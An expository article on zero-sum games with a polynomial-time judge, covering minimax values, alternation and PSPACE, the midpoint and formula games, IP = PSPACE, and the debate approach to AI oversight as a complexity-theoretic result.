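# Zero-sum games with a polynomial-time judge, and the hard problems they reward players for solving

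## What does it mean for a game to solve a problem?

In computational complexity theory, a zero-sum game with a polynomial-time judge is a contest in which one player argues for yes and the other for no on a yes-or-no question. A judge with modest computing power exchanges messages with both and then names a winner. Theorists design the rules so that the player on the correct side can usually or always win, whatever the opponent does. The judge can thus learn an answer it could not have worked out alone. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, trace the classical theory to 1990s papers by Koller and Megiddo; Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor; Feige and Kilian; and others. Much of the literature calls the judge a referee or verifier, and the players provers or debaters.

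### Problems and their classes

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a given number is prime. Theorists identify the problem with the set of inputs whose answer is yes, written as strings of zeros and ones, and call this set a language. Deciding a language L means determining, for any string x, whether x belongs to L.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in n, the length of the input. A bound of n³ qualifies, but 2ⁿ does not. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Complexity classes group languages by the resources needed to decide them.

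- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is prime is one of them, though it took until 2002 for three computer scientists in Kanpur to prove it, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-inputs have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a Sudoku puzzle, on a grid of any size, the filled-in grid is the certificate.
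- PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. An example is generalised geography, which Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes: two players take turns to push a marker along the arrows of a network, each arrow serves only once, and whoever cannot move loses. To find out who wins, a program can search one line of play after another and reuse the same memory.
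- EXP allows exponential time, meaning 2 raised to a polynomial in n. Chess on an n-by-n board belongs here, if the rules let a game run for exponentially many moves.
- NEXP is the exponential version of NP, with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. Imagine a road map with 2ⁿ junctions, too large to write out, and a short program that computes whether a road joins any two of them. Is there a route that visits every junction exactly once? The route is the certificate.
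- BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with coin flips can solve with an error of at most 1/3 on every input. To test whether two long algebraic formulas always agree, a program can substitute random numbers and compare the results.

Each of the Sudoku, geography, chess and road-map problems is also complete for its class, which means that any other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Each is therefore as hard as any problem in its class.

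In the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP, each class contains the one before, and BPP lies between P and PSPACE. P differs from EXP. To prove this, let D be a program that reads the text of another program, padded with blanks to length n, runs that program on the same padded text for up to 2ⁿ steps, and returns the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. A program that needs only nᵏ steps finishes within 2ⁿ steps once the padding is long enough, and D then gives a different answer. So no polynomial-time program matches D on every input. A related argument separates NP from NEXP.

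It follows that at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP is a real increase, but nobody has proved which. It is very widely believed, but not proved, that P differs from PSPACE and that BPP differs from EXP. The second belief matters for games because the judge may flip coins. The argument with D fails for randomised programs because running one through all the outcomes of nᵏ coin flips takes about 2^(nᵏ) steps, and no single exponential bound covers every k.

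In late 2026, AI companies claimed several results close to these questions, but none settles them. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proof had passed machine checks, that no full review by mathematicians was on record, and that the result would not by itself separate P from NP. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI preprint also contains an unreviewed proof that circuits need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, to detect duplicates in a list. Proving that a problem lies outside P this way would require a bound above every polynomial.

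Both companies also say their models have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that certain problems in NP require nearly exhaustive search. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* described an independent review that researchers were helping to organise. If the refutation stands, some of these problems can be solved faster than most people assumed, though they would not necessarily be in P. It is therefore safer to read "hard" as describing a problem's class than as predicting its running time.

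### The players, the judge and the value

In Feigenbaum's set-up, both players and the judge read the same input x. The yes-player claims that x belongs to L, and the no-player denies it. All messages pass through the judge, a program that runs in polynomial time and may flip coins. Each player sees the other's exchange with the judge only where the judge passes something on. A game in which the judge passes on every move is a public-move game, like chess, and one in which each player sees only its own exchange with the judge is a private-message game. Because the judge runs in polynomial time, a play consists of polynomially many messages of polynomial length. The yes-player wins if the judge then accepts, and the no-player wins if it rejects. The game is zero-sum because whatever raises one player's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

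A pure strategy fixes a player's next message for everything the player might have seen so far. Suppose the judge sends a 10-bit question and the player replies with one bit. There are 1,024 possible questions, so a pure strategy is a table of 1,024 replies, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, a number with 309 digits. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one at random before the play and then follows it. Feigenbaum notes that, in general, a pure strategy has size exponential in n, and a mixed strategy can be doubly exponential.

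Write M(p, q) for the probability that the judge accepts when the yes-player uses the mixed strategy p and the no-player uses q. The yes-player looks for the p whose worst case is best, and the no-player looks for the q that leaves the yes-player the least. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, states that in a finite game these two searches arrive at the same number:

max over p of min over q of M(p, q) = min over q of max over p of M(p, q).

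This number is the value of the game. Neither player loses anything by announcing its mixed strategy in advance, as long as the random draw stays secret. The theorem also extends beyond finite games. *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (Gutoski and Wu, 2010) uses a version in which each player's strategies form a convex compact set and the payoff is linear in each player's choice.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, p* and q*, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium yields the value v. The yes-player cannot improve on p* against q*, so M(p*, q*) is the most the yes-player can get against q*, which is at least v. The no-player cannot improve on q* against p*, so M(p*, q*) is also the least that p* can get, which is at most v.

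A small example shows why players need to mix. The yes-player sends the judge evidence A or B, and the no-player, without seeing which, sends a rebuttal of A or of B. The judge always accepts evidence that isn't rebutted. A matching rebuttal cuts the chance of acceptance to 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B.

| Probability that the judge accepts | No-player rebuts A | No-player rebuts B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-player sends A | 1/4 | 1 |
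| Yes-player sends B | 1 | 1/2 |

With pure strategies, the yes-player can guarantee only a 1/2 chance of winning, by sending B, and the no-player can guarantee nothing, since either rebuttal is certain to lose if the yes-player sends the other piece of evidence. If the yes-player instead sends A with probability p, the judge accepts with probability p/4 + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p/4 against a rebuttal of A, and p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2 against a rebuttal of B. The first probability falls as p grows and the second rises, so the yes-player maximizes the smaller of the two by making them equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 7/10. The table is symmetric, so the no-player can likewise hold the yes-player to 7/10 by rebutting A with probability 2/5. The value of the game is therefore 7/10, and the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

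### When a game decides a language

A value of 7/10 means nothing until one compares it with the values on other inputs. In what Feigenbaum calls the approximate model, a game system decides a language L if two conditions hold:

- for every x in L, the yes-player has a mixed strategy with which the judge accepts with probability at least 2/3, whatever the no-player does;
- for every x outside L, the no-player has a mixed strategy with which the judge accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the yes-player does.

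Every yes-input gives a game with value at least 2/3, and every no-input gives a game with value at most 1/3. The difference between these two bounds is called the gap. If the table above belongs to a yes-input, it meets the first condition. On a no-input, the same judge might accept unrebutted evidence with probability 1/2 and never accept rebutted evidence. Both players would then mix evenly, giving the game a value of 1/4. Each condition requires good play only from the side that is right, and there is no guarantee if that side plays badly.

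The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention. Gutoski and Wu allow any two thresholds that differ by at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n, because the judge can repeat the game in sequence and take a majority vote. With thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, the majority after N plays is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), provided the player on the correct side uses its optimal strategy afresh each time. For 360 plays, that is about two in a billion. Adapting from one play to the next doesn't help the opponent, because the guarantee holds against every strategy in every play.

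Feigenbaum also describes an exact model, in which the game's value is at least 1/2 on yes-inputs and below 1/2 on no-inputs. The gap between these values can be exponentially small, in which case a polynomial-time judge cannot repeat the game often enough to detect it.

An interactive proof has the same kind of judge but only one player, an untrusted prover who argues for yes on every input. Some strategy of the prover must convince the judge on a yes-input, just as in a game, but every strategy must fail on a no-input. The judge has to catch each false argument itself, whereas in a game it can leave much of that work to an opponent who wins by exposing false arguments.

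Suppose a player claims that a certain Sudoku puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows a short certificate for such claims in general, so a lone prover who can send only one message has no known way to prove them. In a game, the judge asks the no-player, who disputes the claim, for a filled-in grid, checks it, and accepts the claim if the grid is wrong or missing. The game's value is 1 if the puzzle has no solution and 0 if it has one. Games are also at least as powerful as interactive proofs, because the judge can ignore the no-player.

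The class RG, for refereed games, contains the problems that private-message games with such a gap can decide, and RG(k) contains those that can be decided in k turns. A turn is one set of messages in one direction. If both players send the judge a message and the judge then decides, the game has one turn. If the judge first sends each player a question and then collects the answers, the game has two turns, which make up one round.

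Papers disagree on whether to count rounds or turns. Feige and Kilian counted rounds, so their RG(1) is the class that Ghosh and Watrous, as well as Gutoski and Wu, call RG(2). *Short Quantum Games* also counts rounds and writes RG₁. According to Gutoski and Wu, the switch to counting turns began with Jain and Watrous, who needed a symbol for games of a single turn. Feigenbaum's survey uses "round" to mean one player's move in public-move games, but a question with its answers in private-message games. From here on, the k in RG(k) is the number of turns.

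### Three different costs

Judging one play takes polynomial time by definition. In geography, the judge only has to check that each move follows an unused arrow and detect when a player is stuck. The judge of such a game does little work, no matter how much computation it takes to play well.

Playing optimally means producing the right message each time one is due. A player can work out each message when it is needed instead of writing out its whole strategy, which could take exponential space. This may still require far more computation than the judge could perform, but it may require very little if the player already has a good strategy in compact form.

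Finding an optimal strategy from only the input and the rules is a separate task from playing one, and one-turn games show how different the two can be. Ghosh and Watrous cite a result of Althöfer and of Lipton and Young that in such games each player has a nearly optimal strategy that picks uniformly at random from a list of only polynomially many messages. The list can be built by drawing k messages at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one message of the opponent, the chance that the list does worse than the original strategy by more than ε is at most e^(−2kε²). If messages have m bits, the opponent has 2ᵐ of them, so once k exceeds m ln 2/(2ε²), these chances add up to less than 1, and some list must do at most ε worse than the original strategy against every message. For 100-bit messages and ε = 0.1, a list of 3,466 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible messages is enough.

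A player who has such a list needs only one random draw to play. But the proof gives no practical way to find the list, because it starts by sampling from an optimal strategy, which the player doesn't have.

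## How hard are games in which every move is public?

When players take turns and see every earlier move, neither needs to randomize. At each turn, some move is at least as good as all the others, and a player loses nothing if the opponent predicts it. If the judge also flips no coins, one player can force a win, so the value of the game is either 1 or 0.

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) showed that such games, when they last polynomially many moves, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The paper states the result for an alternating machine, a hypothetical computer whose computation can split into branches. At an existential split the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a universal split only if every branch does. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes the same machine as a game. The yes-player chooses the branch at existential splits, the no-player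 chooses at universal ones, and a polynomial-time judge reads the choices and names the winner. The machine accepts exactly when the yes-player can force a win.

The proof of the theorem has two parts. One shows that a program with polynomial memory can always find out who wins, and the other shows that every problem in PSPACE can be turned into such a game.

### Searching the tree of plays

If a game has m moves of ℓ bits each, the possible plays form a tree with 2^ℓ branches at each position and 2^(mℓ) complete plays. A program can search this tree depth first. It follows one play to the end, runs the judge and records the winner, then goes back one move and tries the next message. A position is a win for the yes-player if it is the yes-player's turn and at least one message leads to a win, or if it is the no-player's turn and every message does. Once the program has settled a position,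 it keeps the one-bit result and erases everything below that position.

At any moment the program stores only the current play, which takes mℓ bits, some bookkeeping, and the judge's working memory. The judge runs in polynomial time, so it uses at most polynomial memory, which the program reuses for the next play. With 20 moves of 10 bits, the current play takes 200 bits, while the tree contains about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ plays. Searching the tree at a billion plays a second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years, which PSPACE allows because it limits memory and not time.

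The search also works with public coin flips. For each position, the program stores the probability that the yes-player wins instead of a single bit. It takes the largest probability among the next positions when the yes-player moves, the smallest when the no-player moves, and the average at a coin flip. If the judge flips c coins, each probability is a whole number divided by 2ᶜ, so the program can store it in c + 1 bits plus a record of c.

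### The quantified-formula game

For the other direction, it helps to start with a game played on a logical formula, which Goldberg (2022), in *PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, calls the formula game. Take three variables, each either true or false, and the formula

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The yes-player chooses x, then the no-player chooses y, then the yes-player chooses z. The judge substitutes the three values and declares the yes-player the winner if the formula is true. There are eight possible plays.

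| Values of x and y | Winner if z is true | Winner if z is false |
|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | no-player | yes-player |
| x true, y false | yes-player | no-player |
| x false, y true | no-player | yes-player |
| x false, y false | no-player | no-player |

The yes-player can force a win by setting x to true and then setting z to the opposite of whatever the no-player chooses for y. Setting x to false would lose, because the no-player could then set y to false, which makes the first bracket false whatever z is. In logical notation, ∃x ∀y ∃z (formula) is true, which means that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes the formula true. The symbols ∃ and ∀ are called quantifiers, and the yes-player chooses the variables that follow ∃.

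The order of the moves matters, even when the formula stays the same. If the yes-player has to choose both x and z before the no-player chooses y, the no-player wins by setting y equal to z. If y and z are both true, the third bracket is false, and if they are both false, the second bracket is false. The statement ∃x ∃z ∀y (formula) is therefore false.

Even on a formula with a thousand variables, the judge only substitutes values and checks the brackets. But Stockmeyer and Meyer proved, as Fortnow recounts, that determining who can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Most later proofs that a game is PSPACE-hard start from this game, including Schaefer's for generalised geography. A second game shows how a formula with alternating quantifiers can express a computation with an exponential number of steps, which is far from obvious.

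### The midpoint game

The state of a program that uses polynomial memory consists of everything needed to continue the run, including the contents of memory and the position in the code. If s bits describe a state, there are at most 2ˢ states. A deterministic program that halts never repeats a state before halting, so it finishes within 2ˢ steps. We can make the program erase its memory before it accepts, so that there is only one accepting final state, and stay in its final state from then on. The program then accepts if and only if the starting state leads to the accepting one in exactly 2ˢ steps.

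In the midpoint game, the yes-player claims that it does. To defend a claim that state A leads to state B in T steps, the yes-player names a state M and asserts that the program is in M after T/2 steps. This splits the claim into two: that A leads to M in T/2 steps, and that M leads to B in T/2 steps. The no-player picks one to dispute, and the players repeat the procedure on it.

If T is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, the dispute concerns 524,288 steps after one round, 262,144 after two, and a single step after 20. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with the claim.

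At least one half of a false claim is false, because if A led to M in T/2 steps and M led to B in another T/2, A would lead to B in T steps. The no-player can therefore pick a false half in every round, whatever state the yes-player names, and the judge ends up with a false claim about one step. If the original claim is true, the yes-player names the state that the program is in halfway, so both halves are true and the no-player has no false half to pick.

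For example, consider a program whose state is a number from 1 to 100. Each step doubles the number and subtracts 101 if the result is above 100. Starting from 1, the program reaches 92 after 524,288 steps and 81 after 1,048,576. (The number returns to 1 every 100 steps, which makes these figures easy to check, but the players don't need this shortcut.) The yes-player falsely claims that the final number is 50.

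In the first round the yes-player names 92 as the midpoint, which is correct, so the no-player disputes the second half, the claim that 92 leads to 50 in 524,288 steps. In the second round the yes-player names 32. The second half is now true, because 32 does lead to 50 in 262,144 steps. But the first half is false, because 92 leads to 68 in that time, so the no-player disputes it. The yes-player can move the error from one half to the other but cannot get rid of it. After 20 rounds the judge might have to check the claim that 30 turns into 61 in one step, which it rejects because doubling 30 gives 60.

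In general, the game needs at most s rounds, and in each round the yes-player sends s bits and the no-player sends one. If a state takes 1,000 bits, the whole play takes about a million bits, although the run whose outcome it decides could last 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. The length of the play grows with the square of the memory, and Chandra and colleagues prove the same bound.

Their version also covers programs that may guess, where several states can follow a given one and the program accepts if any sequence of guesses succeeds. The yes-player names the midpoint of a successful run. The tree search can find the winner of this game without guessing, so guessing doesn't let polynomial-space programs solve any problems outside PSPACE. Savitch had already proved this. The corresponding question for polynomial time, P versus NP, is still open.

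The midpoint game also shows why the formula game is complete. The bits of each midpoint become variables that the yes-player chooses, and the choice of half becomes a variable for the no-player. The formula at the end expresses the judge's check of one step. Because the no-player's variable selects a half, the formula needs only one copy of this check, and each round only adds more variables. If the formula had to describe both halves in every round, it would contain 1,048,576 copies after 20 rounds.

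### Fewer moves and more moves

In the proof, the number of moves grows with the input. If the rules fix that number instead, the problems the games can decide form the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. With no moves, the judge must answer alone, and the problems are those in P. With one move by the yes-player, the problems are those in NP, because the move serves as the certificate.

In a two-move game, the yes-player has to send a first move that wins against every reply. Fortnow gives an example from work by Umans, which is to decide whether a given formula of a certain simple type has an equivalent formula of size at most s. The yes-player sends a formula of at most that size, and the no-player looks for values of the variables on which the two formulas disagree. The judge then evaluates both formulas on those values. Umans proved that this problem is complete for the second level,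 written Σ₂. Σₖ contains the problems that k alternating moves can decide when the yes-player goes first, and Πₖ contains the problems they can decide when the no-player goes first.

The hierarchy grew out of a problem of the second kind. Meyer and Stockmeyer asked how hard it is to recognise a formula that has no shorter equivalent. The no-player moves first by naming a shorter formula, and the yes-player replies with values of the variables for which the two formulas differ. For the formula (x or y) and (x or not y), the no-player names "x" and wins, because the two formulas agree for all values of x and y.

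Nobody has proved that the levels are distinct. If P equals NP, every level equals P, because a polynomial-time program could work out the last move from the earlier ones, making that move unnecessary, and the same argument removes the other moves one at a time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains anything outside the hierarchy either. If it doesn't, the formula game lies at some level, say the fifth. Every problem in PSPACE translates into the formula game, so five moves would be enough for all of them, and the higher levels would add nothing. Most theorists expect each level to add new problems, and hence expect that a game whose length grows with the input can decide more than any game of fixed length.

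Much longer games are harder still. Checkers on an n-by-n board is complete for PSPACE if the rules limit the number of turns to a polynomial in n. The ordinary rules set no such limit, and in 1984 Robson proved that checkers without one is complete for EXP. This matches another theorem in *Alternation*, that alternating machines with polynomial memory and unlimited time decide exactly the problems in EXP. Games like checkers have only exponentially many positions, so a program with exponential time can list them all and mark the won ones, working back from the final positions until no mark changes. The longest of these games have too many moves for a polynomial-time judge to check, so they fall outside the definition used here.

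### Replacing the opponent with coin tosses

In the midpoint game, the no-player contributes only one bit per round, but the toy program suggests that a coin flip could not replace the player's choice. A yes-player with a false claim can name the true midpoint each time, so that only one half is false. A fair coin picks that half with probability 1/2, so it picks correctly in all 20 rounds only once in 1,048,576 plays, which is no better than checking a random step of the computation.

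In *Games against nature*, Papadimitriou (1985) studied games in which coin tosses replace every move of the no-player, using the exact model with its threshold of 1/2. Feigenbaum reports his main result, that these games still decide exactly PSPACE. The tree search with averages gives the upper bound.

For the lower bound, let coin tosses choose the no-player's k variables in the formula game. If the yes-player can force a win, it wins with probability 1. If not, every strategy it could adopt loses to at least one of the 2ᵏ sequences of tosses, so it wins with probability at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Then let the judge toss one more coin and reject on tails. This halves both probabilities, to 1/2 and at most 1/2 − 2^(−k−1).

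That proof depends heavily on the exact threshold. With 20 variables for the coins, a yes-input and a no-input may differ in value by as little as one part in 2,097,152. Each additional variable halves that difference, which soon becomes too small to detect by repeated play.

Arthur-Merlin games, which Babai and Moran studied, follow the same rules but require the usual gap of 2/3 against 1/3. They are a form of interactive proof in which the prover sees all the judge's coin tosses. For several years nobody knew how much such games could decide. According to the Boston University course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had an interactive proof for counting problems on 13 December 1989, and Shamir had extended it to all of PSPACE by 26 December. Shamir published the result in *IP = PSPACE* (1992), where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

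The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose a prover claims to know how many choices of values make the formula from the table true. The right number is 3. The judge turns the formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The count is the sum of this polynomial over all eight combinations of 0 and 1. The judge asks the prover to sum over y and z only, which leaves a polynomial g(x). An honest prover sends g(x) = x + 1, and the judge confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.

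Suppose instead that the prover claims 4. The honest polynomial would fail the check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The judge picks a random number r, doing all arithmetic modulo a prime such as 101, and asks the prover to defend the value at x = r. The two polynomials agree only at r = 0. At r = 10, for instance, the prover has to claim that the remaining sum is 21 when it is 11. The prover then has a false claim to defend in the next round, where the judge treats y in the same way. When no variables remain, the judge evaluates the polynomial itself and exposes the false value.

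Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most d/p in each round, where p is the prime. Over all the rounds, the probability is at most nd/p, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, degree 300 and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, that is less than 3 in 10²⁶. The random question can replace the no-player because a lie about the total makes almost every value the judge might ask for wrong.

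To cover all of PSPACE, the protocol must also handle "for every", which becomes a product of the values at 0 and 1. Each product can double the degree, so after many of them the prover would have to send exponentially long polynomials. *Lecture Notes 22* avoids this by replacing powers such as y² and y³ with y, which changes nothing when y is 0 or 1. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, build the proof on the midpoint game instead. They construct a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 correspond to the two halves of the disputed run. The judge asks about a random point instead of either half, and a lie in either one almost certainly shows up there.

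Replacing the opponent with coin tosses changes what short games can do. Any fixed number of rounds is then equivalent to two, as Beame and Lowd (2004) point out in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, whereas polynomially many rounds reach the whole polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE beyond it. If a fixed number of rounds against coin tosses could establish that a formula is never true, the hierarchy would collapse, according to a 1987 result of Boppana, Håstad and Sipser. Against a real opponent, one move is enough to establish this, because the no-player loses unless it produces values that make the formula true.

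When every move is public, one untrusted prover can match two opposed players. The proof relies on applying algebra to the formula's internal structure, which is why IP = PSPACE, unlike the two-player theorem, can fail when all parties consult an oracle.

### The debate theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) brought the two-player result into AI research. It proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. To estimate how much such a judge could learn, the paper replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. It proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate solves the problem, a result it summarises as DEBATE = PSPACE.

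Mathematically, this result is the lower bound of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in a new setting. Its two-sentence proof cites a textbook theorem on quantified formulas. The tree search gives the matching upper bound. The paper adds a parallel between the number of moves and methods of training. Supervised learning, in which a system imitates answers that the judge could give, corresponds to P. Reinforcement learning, in which the judge only scores a finished answer, corresponds to NP. Training two systems against each other corresponds to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and debates whose length grows with the question reach PSPACE.

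Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576, with 43,390 in the lower half of the range and 38,635 in the upper half. A debater who claims 82,026 must give a wrong count for at least one half. The opponent picks that half, and after 20 rounds of halving they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. The fastest exact algorithm the paper cites for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The same method settles disputes about long simulations, but only deterministic ones, since a random process has no single correct state halfway through. The paper also describes the class of counting problems as strictly smaller than PSPACE, which many people believe but nobody has proved.

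It is less clear how far the theorem applies to human judges. In the theorem, the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, but a human judge has fixed abilities and makes mistakes. The theorem also assumes optimal play, which players with limited computing power may not manage. The paper calls these complexity arguments analogies and says that practical learning algorithms are unlikely to achieve all of PSPACE. It concludes, more modestly, that in theory the judge's feedback need not limit the system.

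The link between PSPACE and public-move games holds under many changes to the rules, and Feigenbaum calls it "extremely robust". The games decide the same problems whether the opponent is a strategist or a coin, and whether the judge uses an exact threshold of 1/2 or requires a wide gap. This remains true if the judge reads only a constant number of bits of the play, provided the players encode their moves suitably. Feigenbaum found no comparable class for games in which the players cannot see everything. In those games, changes in what the players know or remember can change which problems the judge can settle.

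## Why does a cheap judge reward expensive computation?

A game can have a polynomial-time judge even when working out who wins under optimal play is a PSPACE-complete problem. The players cannot avoid the difficulty of that problem, because anyone able to play both sides well could use the two strategies to solve it.

### From optimal play to an answer

Suppose a game decides a language L, with a value of at least 2/3 on yes-inputs and at most 1/3 on no-inputs. Suppose also that two programs, one for each side, play it optimally. Each program reads the input and the messages its player has seen, remembers its own coin flips, and produces the next message in at most T steps. A third program can then decide L by running these two against each other on the input x, using the judge's program to pass messages and determine the winner. It does this 100 times with fresh coin flips and answers yes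 if the judge accepts more than 50 times.

The side that is right wins each play with probability at least 2/3, because its strategy guarantees this against every opponent. For 100 plays, the earlier bound from Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−N/18), limits the error of a majority vote to just under 0.4%. The actual error is about 0.04% if the probability of winning is exactly 2/3.

If a play contains m messages, the 100 plays take at most 100mT steps, plus 100 runs of the judge. Suppose m is 1,000 and every program for L needs at least 10¹⁸ steps on some inputs. The judge's runs add a negligible number of steps, so some message must take about 10¹³ steps to produce. In general, T can be smaller than the time needed to decide L by at most a polynomial factor.

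T has to include the work of finding the strategy from the input. In a one-turn game, for example, that means finding the short list of messages that a player draws from.

The third program needs strategies for both sides because either side could be right. In the formula game, one program can supply both strategies. The statement ∃x ∀y ∃z F is false exactly when ∀x ∃y ∀z (not F) is true, so a program that plays the yes-side of every formula can play the no-side by negating F and swapping ∃ and ∀.

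Conversely, a program that decides who wins the formula game can also be used to play it. In the three-variable example above, the yes-player chooses x first. It tries setting x to true, which leaves the statement ∀y ∃z (y or z) and (not y or not z), and runs the program to check whether this is true. If it is, the player keeps that choice, and otherwise it sets x to false. Each move takes one run of the program, so playing and deciding take the same time up to a polynomial factor.

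This converse can fail for other games, because their rules may make play needlessly hard. For example, a game that decides whether x is even could also require the yes-player to factor a long number. The simulation therefore gives only a lower bound on the computation needed for optimal play.

### What fast optimal play would imply

If both players could compute optimal moves in polynomial time, the consequences would depend on the game and on whether anyone flips coins.

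| Game | Consequence of polynomial-time optimal play | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-complete, no coin flips | P = PSPACE | disbelieved, not refuted |
| PSPACE-complete, with coin flips | BPP = PSPACE | disbelieved, not refuted |
| EXP-complete with short plays, no coin flips | P = EXP | refuted |
| EXP-complete with short plays and coin flips | BPP = EXP | disbelieved, not refuted |
| EXP-complete with exponentially long plays, no coin flips | PSPACE = EXP | disbelieved, not refuted |

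Without coin flips, the third program needs only one play, and its answer is always correct. P = PSPACE would also make P equal to NP, because NP lies between P and PSPACE.

Unless EXP equals PSPACE, a short EXP-complete game needs coin flips from the judge or the players. Suppose the judge flips no coins and the player on the correct side always has a single plan that is certain to win. That plan beats every sequence of messages the opponent could send, so it still wins if the opponent sees everything. The judge could therefore make all the moves public without changing the winner, and short games with public moves decide only problems in PSPACE. When a game does use coin flips, polynomial-time optimal play would imply only that BPP equals EXP, which has not been ruled out, whereas without them it would imply that P equals EXP, which is known to be false.

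No deterministic polynomial-time program can tell from the input which player has the advantage in an EXP-complete game. Any deterministic program that does so takes more than 2^(nᶜ) steps on infinitely many inputs, where n is the input's length and c is a positive constant that depends on the game.

The last row covers games such as checkers on an n-by-n board with no limit on the number of moves. Two programs that choose each move quickly from the current position might still play for exponentially many moves. Simulating them could take exponential time but only polynomial memory, enough for the board and a move counter. Fast optimal play would therefore put EXP inside PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out. The stronger conclusions require each play of the game to be short enough for a polynomial-time judge to follow.

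### What the opponent adds

A judge that does little computation can reward a player for doing much more, even when there is only one player. Take a bag that holds 10 kilograms and four items: A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 12, B weighs 5 and is worth 11, C weighs 4 and is worth 8, and D weighs 3 and is worth 5. The judge asks for a selection that fits in the bag and is worth at least 20. The player sends A and C, and the judge checks the weight by adding 6 + 4 and the value by adding 12 + 8. With four items there are only 16 possible selections, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Nobody has found a method that solves every such problem in polynomial time.

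This is a problem in NP, like every problem in which a single player sends one answer and a polynomial-time judge accepts or rejects it. Further questions from the judge don't help if it flips no coins, because the player can predict them all and send the whole exchange at once. (A lone player can reach PSPACE only because the judge in an interactive proof asks random questions.)

Now suppose the judge must decide whether 20 is the most the bag can hold. The player can show that 20 is possible, but in general has no known short way to show that 21 is not. An opponent can expose a claim that is too low. If the player sends B and C and claims that their value of 19 is the maximum, the opponent wins by sending A and C. If the player claims 20, the opponent has nothing better to send.

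Irving and colleagues illustrate the same step with a choice of holiday. When one debater recommends Alaska, the judge can't tell whether a better destination exists, but the opponent can win by naming one if the judge can compare any two destinations. The first debater should therefore open with the best destination available. The judge may also need arguments to make the comparison. For example, the opponent proposes Bali, the first debater points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and the opponent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

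These alternations separate a strategy from a plan. Someone packing a bag can write down the whole plan in advance for a judge to check line by line, but someone playing Reversi on a large board needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. In a formula game with 40 variables chosen in turn, a complete strategy for the yes-player covers 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plays. A lone player would have to send all of them to prove a win by writing out the strategy. Two players competing in the game send only 40 bits and leave the other branches unexplored.

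One playthrough can stand in for so many only when the players are strong. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A novice can't judge AlphaZero's opening move, but can let two copies of the program finish the game and then count the score. The score is evidence about the opening because each copy looks for the best reply at every turn. The novice would learn almost nothing about the opening from a game between two beginners who started from the same move.

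The number of people deciding is not enough to sort problems into NP and PSPACE. Packing a bag is in NP because the judge can quickly add up the value of a selection. Yes-or-no questions of the form "is a value of at least k possible?" are then enough to find the highest value. If values are whole numbers from 0 to about a million, a binary search needs 20 questions. Choosing an opening move in Reversi is also one person's decision, but checking the choice means working out the rest of the game. Papadimitriou's "Games Against Nature" shows that a planner can face a PSPACE-complete problem even when the only adversary is chance. An opponent matters most to the judge when the correct answer has no short certificate that the judge could check alone.

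### Easy inputs and weak opponents

The hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out, or make unlikely, a fast program that plays optimally on every input, but not one that does so on most inputs.

Randomly generated formulas show how large the difference can be. Take 1,000 variables, half for each player, and 100 brackets such as (x or not y or z), each with three variables picked at random. About one bracket in eight contains only the no-player's variables, and the no-player can make the whole formula false by making any such bracket false. The chance that a formula has no such bracket is less than two in a million. A program that only looks for such a bracket therefore plays optimally on nearly all of these formulas, although the formula game is PSPACE-complete.

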